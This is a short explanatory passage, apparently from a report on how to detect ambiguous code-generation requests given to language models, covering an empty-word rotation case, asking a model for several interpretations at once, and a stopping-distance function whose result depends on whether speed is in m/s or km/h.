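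Both answers are reasonable. Most programming languages count an empty word as part of every word, but it has no letters to rotate, so a program that tries one rotation per letter tries none and returns false. Repeating the request in either language alone would have suggested that there was nothing to decide. The researchers found this single case by examining results by hand, so it doesn't show how often changing the language would help.

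A more direct approach is to ask the model for several interpretations of the request in one answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains, for questions and database queries, that a model writing alternatives one after another has the earlier ones in its context and is therefore more likely to produce something different. Separate answers to the same request are generated without that context, so each may repeat the most common interpretation.

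For the stopping-distance function, the instruction might be to write a second program that fits the request equally well but returns a different result for the same input. One program might take speed in m/s and the other in km/h. For an input of 100, they would return 728 m and 56 m, and the user would see that the unit matters.

However, a model forced to give an alternative will produce a second reading even if the request allows only one, so a difference between the programs no longer shows that the request is ambiguous. The same caution applies to Hammad and Nojiri's collider module, which proposes two readings for every phrase it flags. None of these studies measures how often a forced alternative reveals an assumption that all the ordinary programs share.
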